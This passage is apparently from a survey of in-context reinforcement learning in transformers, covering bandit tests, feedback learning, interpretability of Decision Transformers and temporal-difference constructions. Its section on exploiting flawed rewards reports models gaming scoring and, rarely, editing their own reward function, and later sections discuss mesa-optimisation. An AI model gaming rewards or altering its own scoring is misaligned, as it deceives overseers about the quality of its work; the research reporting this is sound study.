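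The successful design also depends on a program that summarises the history. Averages would be a poor summary if there were many options and only a few tries of each.

### Newer models on similar tests

*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) adapted the successful prompt, including its summary, for newer models. Its bandits have three arms, with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. It measures regret on a scale from 0, for always choosing the best arm, to 1, for always choosing the worst. Choosing at random scores 0.5 on average.

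They also changed the names of the arms. Some names were meaningless, such as "f4tjo5", while others were "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". The descriptive names could be accurate or misleading, and when they were misleading, the worst arm was called "Highest". The table gives the results for rewards without noise.

| Method | Meaningless names | Accurate names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
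| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| UCB, which ignores names | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With meaningless names, Gemini and Qwen did as well as UCB. This test is easier than the one from 2024, because without noise, trying each arm once is enough to find the best one. Even so, misleading names made Qwen and OLMo do worse than random choice.

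The models also explored much more when the average rewards were −25, −50 and −75. Subtracting 100 from every reward doesn't change which arm is best or by how much, so it doesn't affect how much UCB explores. Austin and colleagues think that language models process a reward relative to the scale typical of their training text.

A larger model is not always better at these problems. In *TextBandit* (2025), which gives feedback in words, Qwen3-4B chose the best arm 89.2% of the time and Qwen3-8B only 37.5%. The larger model kept producing reasoning when the test required a short answer, which may explain part of the gap.

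*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) tested more powerful models on a harder problem. The model plays a scientist looking for the best of 160,000 candidate proteins, and it can make 60 measurements over 15 rounds. Each measurement is noisy, so the model has to choose between testing new candidates and re-testing promising ones. Most candidates don't work at all, and the program rejects orders to measure them. At the end, the model picks one candidate, and that candidate's true value is the model's score.

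The table gives results for an artificial set of candidates and for a real protein, GB1, with its chemical names scrambled so that no model could answer from memory. The highest possible value is 8.76 in both. The simple rule tries small changes to its best candidate and re-tests that candidate a fixed number of times per round.

| Method | Re-tests, artificial | Final pick, artificial | Re-tests, GB1 | Final pick, GB1 |
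|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| Simple rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

On the artificial set, every model made a worse final pick than the simple rule. On GB1, only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the rule, and Karim and Keon consider that lead uncertain. The rule had an advantage because Karim and Keon chose its number of re-tests after seeing which number worked best on each set. The models also had no tools and no notes of their own, so agents with more support might do better.

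Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 re-tested candidates too often, while Gemini 3.1 Pro often trusted a single lucky reading. A summary of past readings, which had helped GPT-4 in 2024, changed the first three models' share of re-tests by at most five percentage points. A list of untried candidates reduced that share in all three. Part of their problem was therefore difficulty coming up with new candidates, which a bandit with three or five named arms doesn't test.

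### Learning categories from right and wrong answers

In a bandit, the model faces the same choice every time. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) uses tasks where each input is different. One of them, Banking77, consists of messages from bank customers in 77 categories, such as "declined transfer". The model names a category for each message, and the program then reports only whether that category was correct. This continues for 10,000 messages, and the researchers measure accuracy on a separate set of messages every 500 steps.

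When the prompt contained all the past answers, right and wrong, the models learned little or nothing. Two changes helped:

1. The program keeps only the right answers.
2. For each new message, it includes each stored answer with a probability of 10%. The prompt therefore keeps changing, which makes the model's guesses more varied.

With both changes, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on Banking77 rose from 6% to 72%. It reached 86% when the prompt contained as many correctly labelled examples as would fit.

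Monea and colleagues also varied the feedback. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on Banking77 and on CLINC150, a similar task with 150 categories. Every row except the first uses the random selection of past answers.

| Contents of the prompt | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| No past answers | 17.2% | 24.6% |
| Past answers without feedback | 30.8% | 38.8% |
| Past answers with reversed feedback | 28.2% | 44.8% |
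| Past answers with true feedback | 45.8% | 58.2% |
| Right answers only | 66.0% | 81.4% |

The gains without feedback or with reversed feedback range from 11 to 20 points, though Monea and colleagues call them negligible. Including the model's past answers in the prompt therefore helps even without true feedback. True feedback adds another 15 points on Banking77 and 19 on CLINC150.

Accuracy improves most when the program removes the wrong answers. This is much like filtered behaviour cloning, except that the examples go into the prompt instead of changing the weights. The model still has to find the right answers by guessing, but the program separates good behaviour from bad. Wrong answers alone raised accuracy by 4 points on Banking77 and lowered it by 4 points on CLINC150, which is unsurprising because a wrong answer rules out only one of 77 or 150 categories.

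The best evidence that the reward causes learning comes from a version with meaningless category names, such as "label" followed by a number, so the model can't guess from the name which messages belong to a category. Llama, using only right answers, still improved its accuracy on Banking77 from 2% to 45%. Monea and colleagues saw no improvement on such tasks without feedback.

### Repeated attempts with scores

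Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, had models attempt the same problem many times. After each attempt, they added the answer and its score to the prompt. In the main version, they alternated between telling the model to give an answer unlike any earlier one and telling it to give one that would score higher.

One test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. For example, 4, 4, 6 and 8 give (6 − 4) × (4 + 8) = 24. GPT-4.1 made the attempts and scored each step by judging whether 24 could still be reached. A separate program checked the answers. The table gives the share of 100 problems that each method solved at least once within 50 attempts (one attempt for the first method).

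| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 6% |
| Independent attempts | 49% |
| Attempts with the model's own written criticism | 47% |
| Attempts with scores, alternating instructions | 90% |
| Attempts with scores, model chooses whether to explore | 84% |

The history improves results compared with independent attempts, but the scores may not be the reason. Independent attempts often repeat the same mistake, so an instruction to avoid all earlier answers could help by itself.

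Song and colleagues therefore tried removing the scores and always asking for a different answer, which worked significantly worse. But this also removed the instruction to improve on earlier answers. They also tried setting every score to 0, and performance fell again. But a score of 0 still marks every attempt as a failure, so this isn't equivalent to removing the scores. Neither test fully isolates the effect of the scores, and Song and colleagues didn't test random scores.

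A different task provides stronger evidence. GPT-4.1 mini received the titles of 30 scientific papers published after its training data ended and had to reproduce their abstracts. The score was the share of the real abstract's wording that appeared in the model's version. The best of 1,024 independent attempts averaged 0.44, while the method with scores reached 0.59 after 200 attempts. The scores gave the model information that it can't have memorised. However, the measure doesn't penalise extra words, so longer abstracts could also have raised the score.

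### When the rewards are wrong

In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran the missing comparison with random rewards. They used two sets of programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests a program passes, and ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments. Qwen-3.5-9B attempted each programming problem 50 times and each ScienceWorld task 10 times, with up to 10 earlier attempts in its prompt.

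The model did clearly better with earlier attempts in the prompt than without them. But random rewards, or none at all, worked about as well as true ones. Reversing the rewards, so that the worst attempts looked best, reduced performance only slightly on the programming problems.

In this experiment, the rewards could also affect which attempts the model made next. Kwon, Koh and colleagues therefore showed six models the same five attempts at each of 60 programming problems and changed only the rewards. In 213 of the 360 combinations of model and problem, the model did no better than with no attempts in its prompt. In 133, the model improved, but random or reversed rewards worked at least as well as true ones. True rewards worked best in the other 14. This count may understate the effect of reward, because ties count against true rewards.

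They also measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B copied an earlier program.

| Contents of the prompt | Outputs matching any of ten attempts | Outputs matching the worst attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 16.3% | 0.7% |
| Attempts without rewards | 34.3% | 3.1% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 30.5% | 2.5% |
| Attempts with every reward set to 0 | about 27% | 2.3% |
| True rewards and an instruction to try something different | about 30% | 2.4% |

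The first row shows how often the model writes the same program without seeing the attempts. Seeing them doubles this rate. True rewards make the model slightly less likely to copy the worst attempt and slightly more likely to copy the best, so it does use them. But an attempt's position matters more than its reward. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list raised its share of outputs from 3.0% to 13.2%.

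Kwon, Koh and colleagues conclude that this is imitation of examples rather than reinforcement learning. Their result seems to conflict with Monea and colleagues' result, but the tasks differ. When category names are meaningless, the model can learn what a category means only from feedback, and one right answer helps it classify similar messages. On a programming problem, the model already knows the language, and learning that a program passed 40% of its tests doesn't show it which line to fix.

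The conflict with Song and colleagues' results is harder to explain, since both groups used ScienceWorld. They used different models and instructions, but neither tested whether this explains the conflict. Kwon, Koh and colleagues tested small and mid-sized models, so larger ones may make better use of rewards.

### Training language models to explore

If ordinary training doesn't reliably teach exploration, developers can train for it directly. *EVOLvE* (Nie et al., 2024) applied algorithm distillation to language models by fine-tuning them on records of UCB runs. These records take little compute to produce, because UCB is a short formula that needs no training.

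UCB gives a bonus to arms with few pulls, so it sometimes picks an arm that has done worse so far. The language model is given the history and trained to name the arm that UCB picked. From many such examples, it learns to try options that have rarely been tried.

Nie and colleagues report that smaller models trained this way can outperform larger models without the training. They also tried a method that does not change the weights, in which a program calculates the averages and bonuses and puts them in the prompt. Both methods need a good algorithm for the problem, and one is available for bandits but not for most tasks people give to language models.

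*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) instead uses reinforcement learning and, like RL², trains the model on its total reward over several attempts at a task. Suppose one strategy succeeds 40% of the time on each of two attempts. Another uses the first attempt to gather information, so it succeeds only 10% of the time on that attempt but 90% on the second. Training on single attempts favours the first strategy because it is more likely to succeed on the first attempt, while training on both attempts together favours the second, which averages 1.0 successes instead of 0.8.

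In Minesweeper, a model trained across attempts played in a more varied and exploratory way. This approach doesn't need a known algorithm to imitate, but it needs many similar environments where the model can practise.

### Learning to exploit a flawed reward

A model that learns from feedback may learn to raise its score without doing the task well. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and Martinez (2024) tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-preview and o1-mini). Each model attempted tasks with flawed scoring, reflected on the feedback and tried again. All four found ways to exploit the scoring. Earlier work had produced such behaviour by training models on a series of tasks with exploitable rewards.

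McKee-Reid and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on high-scoring answers from this process. They found that this may make the model more likely to exploit rewards than standard training does. In very rare cases, the model edited its own reward function. If developers train on such answers, behaviour that a model discovers in context can therefore become part of its weights.

The risk also exists when a language model does the scoring. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) describes one model repeatedly revising an essay to raise the score another model gives it. The scores can keep rising while human ratings of the essay stay the same or fall. The problem was less severe with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5.

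Song and colleagues' method could fail in the same way, since GPT-4.1 scored its own work in two of their tasks. In the Game of 24, the separate program confirmed that the gains were real. For creative writing, another language-model judge did the final check, and it may miss some of the same flaws as the scorer.

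## 2021–2026: what these agents compute internally

Returns and scores measure a model's behaviour, but different computations can produce the same behaviour. A model that walks back to a rewarded cell may estimate the value of every cell in the room, or it may only compare its own coordinates with the reward's.

Researchers have studied what these models compute in several ways, which support different conclusions. A mathematical construction gives weights that would make a transformer carry out a certain algorithm, but training may never produce those weights. Measurements of a trained model's internal vectors can show what information it represents, though the model may not use that information. To find out what causes an action, researchers have to change part of the computation and see whether the action changes as predicted.

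### Attention maps

The earliest evidence comes from attention weights. Chen and colleagues examined them in the Key-to-Door task, where reaching the door brings a reward only if the agent picked up the key earlier. They modified the Decision Transformer to predict the return as well as the actions, and gave it no target return. Its predicted chance of success changed during the episode. In a successful episode, the model attended most to steps near when the agent picked up the key and when it reached the door. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had linked these events to the reward.

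Laskin and colleagues published similar attention maps for five separately trained algorithm distillation models on a task with 50-step episodes. They recorded attention after 200 steps, when the context first filled, and again after 1,900 steps. Both times, the models attended to tokens from several episodes when predicting the next action. This fits their finding that the method needs a context of several episodes.

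A token's effect on the output depends on both its attention weight and its value vector, so a high weight alone doesn't show that the effect is large. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector that would add 0.1 to the score for turning left at full weight. It contributes 0.09. A second token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector that would add 5 contributes 0.5, so it has the larger effect despite its lower weight. After the first layer, each token's vector also contains information from other tokens, so a model that attends to a reward token may be retrieving information other than the reward.

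Even if the rewards affect the action, the attention map doesn't show how. A model that estimates values would attend to past rewards, and so would one that follows Sam Marks's simple rule of returning to wherever a reward appeared.

### A Decision Transformer small enough to take apart

Joseph Bloom (2023), in *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, went further by switching off parts of a model. His agent moves around a small grid by turning left, turning right or going forward, and has to reach a goal square in the corner while obstacles move at random. Walking into a wall or an obstacle ends the episode with a reward of −1. Reaching the goal gives a reward of up to 1, which is smaller the longer the agent takes. The training data came from a PPO agent as it learned the task.

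The model has one layer, with two attention heads (attention operations that run in parallel) and a small feedforward network. Its only inputs are the current return token and the current view. It computes its action at the state token, so the target return can affect the action only if an attention head carries information there from the return token.

With a target of 0.9, the agent avoided walls and obstacles and entered the goal. With a target of 0, it avoided walls, obstacles and the goal, so it survived but earned no reward. With a target of −1, it walked into obstacles but still avoided walls and the goal. Between these values, the agent's returns matched the target poorly, partly because the training data contained few low positive returns and none between −1 and 0.

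The model gives each action a score, and Bloom measured how much each part of the model adds to the score for going forward minus the score for turning right. Raising this difference by 1 multiplies the odds of going forward rather than turning right by about 2.7. The return token is a vector proportional to the target return, and its component in the direction that raises the difference is about 1.13 per unit of target. If an attention head copied this vector unchanged, a target of 0.9 would add about 1.0 to the difference, and a target of −1 would subtract about 1.1.

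The view also affects the action directly, before the model takes the target into account. The table shows the contribution of the square in front of the agent. The environment assigns a number to each object and colour, and Bloom multiplied these numbers by two of the learned weights, 0.27 for the object and −0.742 for the colour.

| Square ahead | Object number | Colour number | Push towards forward over right |
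|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 1.42 |

This part of the model strongly discourages walking into walls and mildly encourages entering the goal, but hardly reacts to obstacles. That explains why the agent avoids walls whatever the target, even when hitting one would give it the −1 it was asked for. The numbering also means that an obstacle, coded as 6, gives the model three-quarters of the input value of a goal, coded as 8. Early versions of the model that learned to avoid obstacles avoided the goal too, until Bloom trained more often on the last step of each episode.

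One attention head handles obstacles. If the square ahead is empty, this head attends to the return token, which pushes the agent forward when the target is positive. If something is in the way, the head attends to the state token instead, which removes the forward push. High object numbers ahead also make the head lower the score for going forward.

Bloom tested this account by replacing each component's output with its average, which removes whatever the component contributes in a particular situation.

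| Component removed | Target return | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| First head | −1 | Enters the goal when approaching from above |
| Second head | 0.9 | Walks into obstacles |
| Feedforward network | −1 | Enters the goal when approaching from the left |

These results are causal evidence that the model's "goal avoidance" uses different mechanisms depending on the direction of approach. Bloom describes the model as a set of associations between a target, a simple fact about the view and an action, which don't require it to plan a route.

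The agent tended to move clockwise around the grid, probably because the PPO agent had done so. Many other squares in the view also affected its choice in ways that Bloom couldn't interpret. He calls the work a proof of concept rather than rigorous evidence. He removed parts of the standard architecture and chose training settings that made the model easier to analyse, so a larger Decision Transformer may be much harder to understand.

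### A model that has to remember

Bloom's next model, MemoryDT, has three layers and takes up to nine time steps as input. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator* (Bloom, 2023), the agent starts beside a key or a ball, then walks down a corridor to a junction with a key on one side and a ball on the other. It gets a reward for going to the object that matches the first one. The task has only four versions, because there are two possible starting objects and two possible arrangements at the junction.

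The training data came from one skilled agent. It acted normally in a third of the episodes, and Bloom made its choices much more random in the rest. MemoryDT walked to the matching object when given a target of 0.9 and usually walked to the other one when given a target of 0. Most of its failures therefore looked deliberate, although the failures in its training data came largely from random choices.

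Bloom traced information about the starting object using activation patching, which copies internal vectors from one run into another. He compared runs that differed only in that object. The information moved in a single step from the observation where the object was visible to the position where the model chose its turn.

The effect of the target was harder to follow, partly because the reward comes only at the end. The same target therefore appears at every step, and patching a single return token would create an unfamiliar input. In one attention map, changing the target from 0.9 to 0 made most later tokens attend to a particular return token. When Bloom patched activations between runs with different targets, one feedforward layer restored 87% of the difference in the model's preference, but the next restored none, which he thought might be a mistake. In later work on robot tasks, hiding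 earlier return tokens barely changed scores, but that doesn't show which return tokens Bloom's model used.

Bloom and Bailey (2023), in *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, studied how the model's input vectors represent the starting object. The model learns a vector for each item at each position, such as "key at column 2, row 6", and adds up the vectors for everything in view. Bloom and Bailey took the vectors for keys and balls at places where the agent might see the starting object, and found the direction along which these vectors varied most. This direction separated keys from balls regardless of position. The model had apparently learned a general "starting object" feature, although its input format does not include one.

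If the model uses this feature, then adding enough "ball" to the input should cancel a key. Bloom and Bailey tested the prediction in two ways:

1. They left the real key in view and added the vectors for two balls at other positions. This moved the model's preference between left and right most of the way to what it would be if the starting object really were a ball. Most of the effects were 80–90% as large as those of a real swap, and the largest was 92%.
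2. They left the objects alone and changed the input vector only along the direction they had found. The preference changed in much the same way.

The second test is more specific because it changes only the feature. The decoys also worked on another model trained on the same data.

The account still has gaps. In one case, a single decoy had 43% of the effect of the pair at one position and 3% at another, although the theory predicts equal effects. Reversing the feature sometimes failed to reverse the turn when the target return was high and the key was on the left of the junction. This appears to be the arrangement in which Bloom had seen the model hesitate and go back to look at the starting object. Bloom and Bailey conclude that the model only approximates the matching rule. They leave open which later computations use the feature and how the target return changes them.

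### Temporal-difference learning in attention layers

Models that learn in context raise the question of whether a transformer could run a reinforcement-learning algorithm as it reads its history. In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) give an exact construction for one part of the problem, estimating the values of states under a fixed policy.

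Let φ be a list of numbers describing a state, and let the value estimate be the weighted sum w·φ. For a record of n steps, temporal-difference learning updates the weights like this:

w ← w + (α/n) Σᵢ δᵢ φᵢ

δᵢ = rᵢ + γ w·φᵢ′ − w·φᵢ

Here φᵢ describes the state at step i, φᵢ′ describes the next state, and rᵢ is the reward. The temporal-difference error δᵢ is how much better the step turned out than the current estimates predicted.

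In the construction, each recorded step is one token containing φᵢ, γφᵢ′ and rᵢ. One more token contains the state whose value the user wants, followed by zeros. Every layer leaves the descriptions alone and changes only the last number in each token, which can be called its slot. The layer compares token j with each recorded step i using this attention score:

score = φᵢ · (γφⱼ′ − φⱼ)

It then multiplies each score by the slot of step i, adds up the results, multiplies the sum by α/n and adds that to the slot of token j. The parts of this update correspond to parts of the layer.

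| Temporal-difference update | Attention layer |
|---|---|
| Reward r | The slot's starting content |
| γw·φ′ − w·φ | What attention has added to the slot so far |
| Error δ | The slot's current content |
| Sum of δᵢφᵢ over the record | Sum of scores multiplied by slots |
| Learning rate α | The size of the attention weights |
| Value estimate w·φ | Minus the slot of the extra token |

Each layer of the network has the same effect as one update of w, so a deeper network performs more updates, though it never stores w as a separate list.

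### One layer worked through

Suppose the record has two steps. The agent moves from A to B with no reward, then from B to the end of the episode with a reward of 1. A is represented by (1, 0), B by (0, 1) and the end by (0, 0), with γ = 0.9 and α = 1. The true values are 1 for B and 0.9 for A. Since n is 2, the layer multiplies each sum by 1/2.

The two slots start at 0 and 1, which are the rewards. In the first layer, the token for the step from A to B has a score of −1 with itself and 0.9 with the step from B. Its slot becomes:

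0 + ½ × (−1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.45

The token for the step from B has a score of 0 with the step from A and −1 with itself, so its slot becomes 1 − ½ = 0.5. If the user asks about B, the extra token's slot falls from 0 to −0.5, so the estimate is 0.5. If the user asks about A, the estimate is still 0, because the only recorded step from A has brought no reward so far.

| After layer | Error, A to B | Error, B to end | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
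|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.125 | 0.45 | 0.875 |

After 15 layers, the estimate for A is within 0.001 of the correct value, 0.9. Wang and colleagues ran a 15-layer network on 300 randomly generated tasks, and its error fell as the record grew longer, while its weights stayed the same.

The example also shows that the effect of a reward moves back only one step per layer. Laskin and colleagues' algorithm distillation transformer had four layers, but in the Dark Room the goal can be eight moves from the start. If every cell had its own value, four such layers could not carry any value from a corner back to the centre. The model still learned nearly optimal routes. It may have used a more efficient form of value learning, such as one that shares values between cells with similar coordinates. Comparing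 the agent's position with that of the last reward would not require passing values back step by step.

### Whether training finds these weights

Lin and colleagues showed that transformers can approximate several reinforcement-learning algorithms, but their constructions are large and complicated. Wang and colleagues later gave a simpler construction and tested whether training produces it.

Ordinary temporal-difference learning adjusted the transformer's weights over many randomly generated tasks. This training optimized for accurate value estimates and did not constrain how the network computed them. The weights still consistently converged to ones that perform temporal-difference updates. The same architecture can also represent the residual gradient method, which multiplies each error by φ − γφ′ instead of φ, but training did not converge to it.

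The temporal-difference algorithm can be read from the trained weights, which is much stronger evidence that the model uses it than falling error alone. The proof is weaker than the experiment. For a single layer, it shows that once the weights have the temporal-difference form, the average training update keeps them in that form. It doesn't show that training always produces that form.

The network in these experiments is also simpler than a standard transformer because it uses linear attention, which omits the softmax step that turns scores into positive weights summing to 1. The worked example needed a score of −1, which softmax would turn into a positive weight, so the construction doesn't carry over directly to a standard transformer. The task is simpler too, because the network only evaluates a policy that something else has chosen.

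### From evaluating a policy to improving it

Liang and Lai extended the construction to methods that improve a policy. In their version, the value weights w have their own token. They gave constructions for SARSA and for actor-critic learning, in which one set of numbers (the critic) estimates values and another (the actor) determines the policy.

The actor's update uses the same error δ. Suppose the agent has two equally likely actions, takes the first and gets an error of 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first action's score rises by 0.5 × 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1, and the other's falls by 0.1. The probability of the first action rises from 50% to about 55%. A negative error would lower that probability.

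Their proof that training finds the SARSA weights is stronger than the 2024 result, but it depends on several assumptions:

- The weights start near a correct solution, and certain blocks of them start at zero.
- Rewards, state descriptions and value weights stay within fixed limits.
- The training tasks and value weights vary enough to expose an error in any relevant part of the layer.
- Errors in one part of the layer don't largely cancel errors in another.

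Under these conditions, idealised training with infinitely small steps converges exponentially fast. Liang and Lai argue that random tasks and some random exploration will generally meet the data requirements. In their experiments, the trained layers had the predicted structure.

But the layer had the correct update to copy at every step, which algorithm distillation doesn't provide.

### Representations in larger models

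Larger models have too many weights to read in this way. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues studied Llama 3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on three simple reinforcement-learning tasks that it could solve in context (*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, 2024).

They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few active features from a large set. Some of these features closely matched temporal-difference errors. In the example above, such a feature would be strong when the first reward arrives and weaker once the model expects it.

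A match like this could be a coincidence, since an autoencoder produces many features. Demircan and colleagues therefore intervened on the features and found that they affect how the model computes both temporal-difference errors and action values. Their result is the most direct evidence that a model trained only to predict text can use something like temporal-difference learning in context.

The finding that models have features tracking reward errors in a simple game may not extend to harder tasks. When Kwon, Koh and colleagues gave smaller language models their past attempts at programming problems, the models did about as well with random rewards as with true ones. A model with such features can still be unable to work out what a score indicates about a faulty program.

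Sequence models can also keep track of a changing environment. In *Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling* (2023), a model learned a navigation task from the initial layout, an instruction in words and the sequence of actions, without receiving the layouts that resulted from those actions. The researchers then trained probes, which are separate models that try to read a particular fact from the model's internal vectors. The probes could reconstruct the intermediate layouts reasonably well.

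This suggests that predicting actions led the model to build something like a map. But a probe can compute part of that map itself, and it can detect information that doesn't affect the agent's next action. An intervention could test whether the agent uses the map by changing an object's location in it and checking whether the agent changes its route.

### Are these agents mesa-optimisers?

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimiser for a trained model that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the model. High returns are not enough to show that a model is a mesa-optimiser, because a table of good actions would also achieve them without searching.

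The model must also have learned the search. The Trajectory Transformer's planner doesn't count, because programmers wrote the search and the network only supplies the predictions.

The best case for mesa-optimisation comes from models that learn in context. A model trained by algorithm distillation improves on new tasks while its weights stay fixed, and its training data come from agents that were optimising their returns. Transformers can carry out temporal-difference and actor-critic updates, and simplified networks have learned such updates through training. Demircan and colleagues found signs that an ordinary language model computes quantities similar to those used in these updates.

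But a network can estimate values without searching for better actions. The network that Wang and colleagues trained would estimate the value of a bad policy as readily as that of a good one. An actor-critic update comes closer to a search because it changes the policy to earn more reward, and repeating the update amounts to searching over policies. In Liang and Lai's experiments, however, a program outside the network repeats the update.

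The evidence also has simpler explanations. A model may recognise the task and do what worked on it in training. That would be enough to explain the behaviour of the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which resembles posterior sampling. Or a model may have learned a collection of heuristics. Bloom's one-layer model dodges obstacles on its way to the goal, and his experiments traced much of this seemingly purposeful behaviour to a few associations between what is ahead and which action to take.

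Another reading is that the model simulates the agents in its data. In his MemoryDT post, Bloom argues that Gato is better described as an "agent simulator" than as an agent, and he applies this idea to his own model. MemoryDT acts like the skilled agent in its data when given a target return of 0.9. If the target is 0, its action preferences are more spread out once it leaves its usual route, as they would be if it were imitating the more random agent. On this view, any goal belongs to the simulated agent and changes with the context.

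A model can both simulate agents and search. If the recorded agents plan, the model may predict them most accurately by planning in a similar way. It would then contain a search, but the objective of that search would change with the agent it was imitating.

### A goal given and a goal inferred

A Decision Transformer receives its goal as a number. When Bloom changed the target return from 0.9 to 0, MemoryDT went to the wrong object with the same weights, so it doesn't have a fixed preference for high returns. A general objective of matching whatever target it receives would require it to compare the likely returns of different actions, and Bloom's analyses found no such comparison. In his one-layer model, the target acts more like a switch between learned responses.

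A model trained by algorithm distillation is not given a target, so it has to infer from past rewards where the goal is. Something in its weights then has to make it return there. This could be a general tendency to seek reward, or a tendency copied from the agents it learned from, which nearly always went back to rewarded places.

Testing a model with penalties could distinguish these possibilities. In the temporal-difference construction, reversing the sign of every reward reverses the sign of every value estimate, because each layer only multiplies the slots by fixed scores and adds them up. A model that chose actions using those estimates would therefore avoid a cell where it lost a point, even if its training had included no penalties, whereas a model that returned to any cell with a nonzero reward would keep going back.

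### What evidence would decide

To show that a model searches, researchers would first need to find the options it evaluates, including actions it doesn't take, and the scores it gives them. They could then raise the score of a rejected action and see whether the model takes it. The interventions by Bloom and Bailey made the model turn the other way at a junction, but this doesn't show that it searches, because there were only two possible turns and a stored response for each would be enough to produce the same result.

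A more demanding test would be to change the goal inside the model while leaving its other computations unchanged, a technique AI safety researchers call retargeting the search. In an unfamiliar maze, a model that searches should find a good route to the new goal, while one that relies on stored routes should get lost or go somewhere familiar. Bloom names retargeting as one of his project's aims, but his grids had too few routes for this test.

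To tell whether a model has an objective of its own or is only simulating one, researchers need training data in which the agents have a consistent flaw. Suppose every recorded learner in a bandit problem ignored the last arm, however large its rewards. After training a model on these records, researchers could put several large rewards from that arm into its context. An accurate simulator would keep ignoring the arm, whereas a model that seeks reward for itself would start to pull it. Even if the model did pull the arm, researchers would still need to intervene on its internal value estimates, because a simple habit of repeating rewarded actions would produce the same choice.
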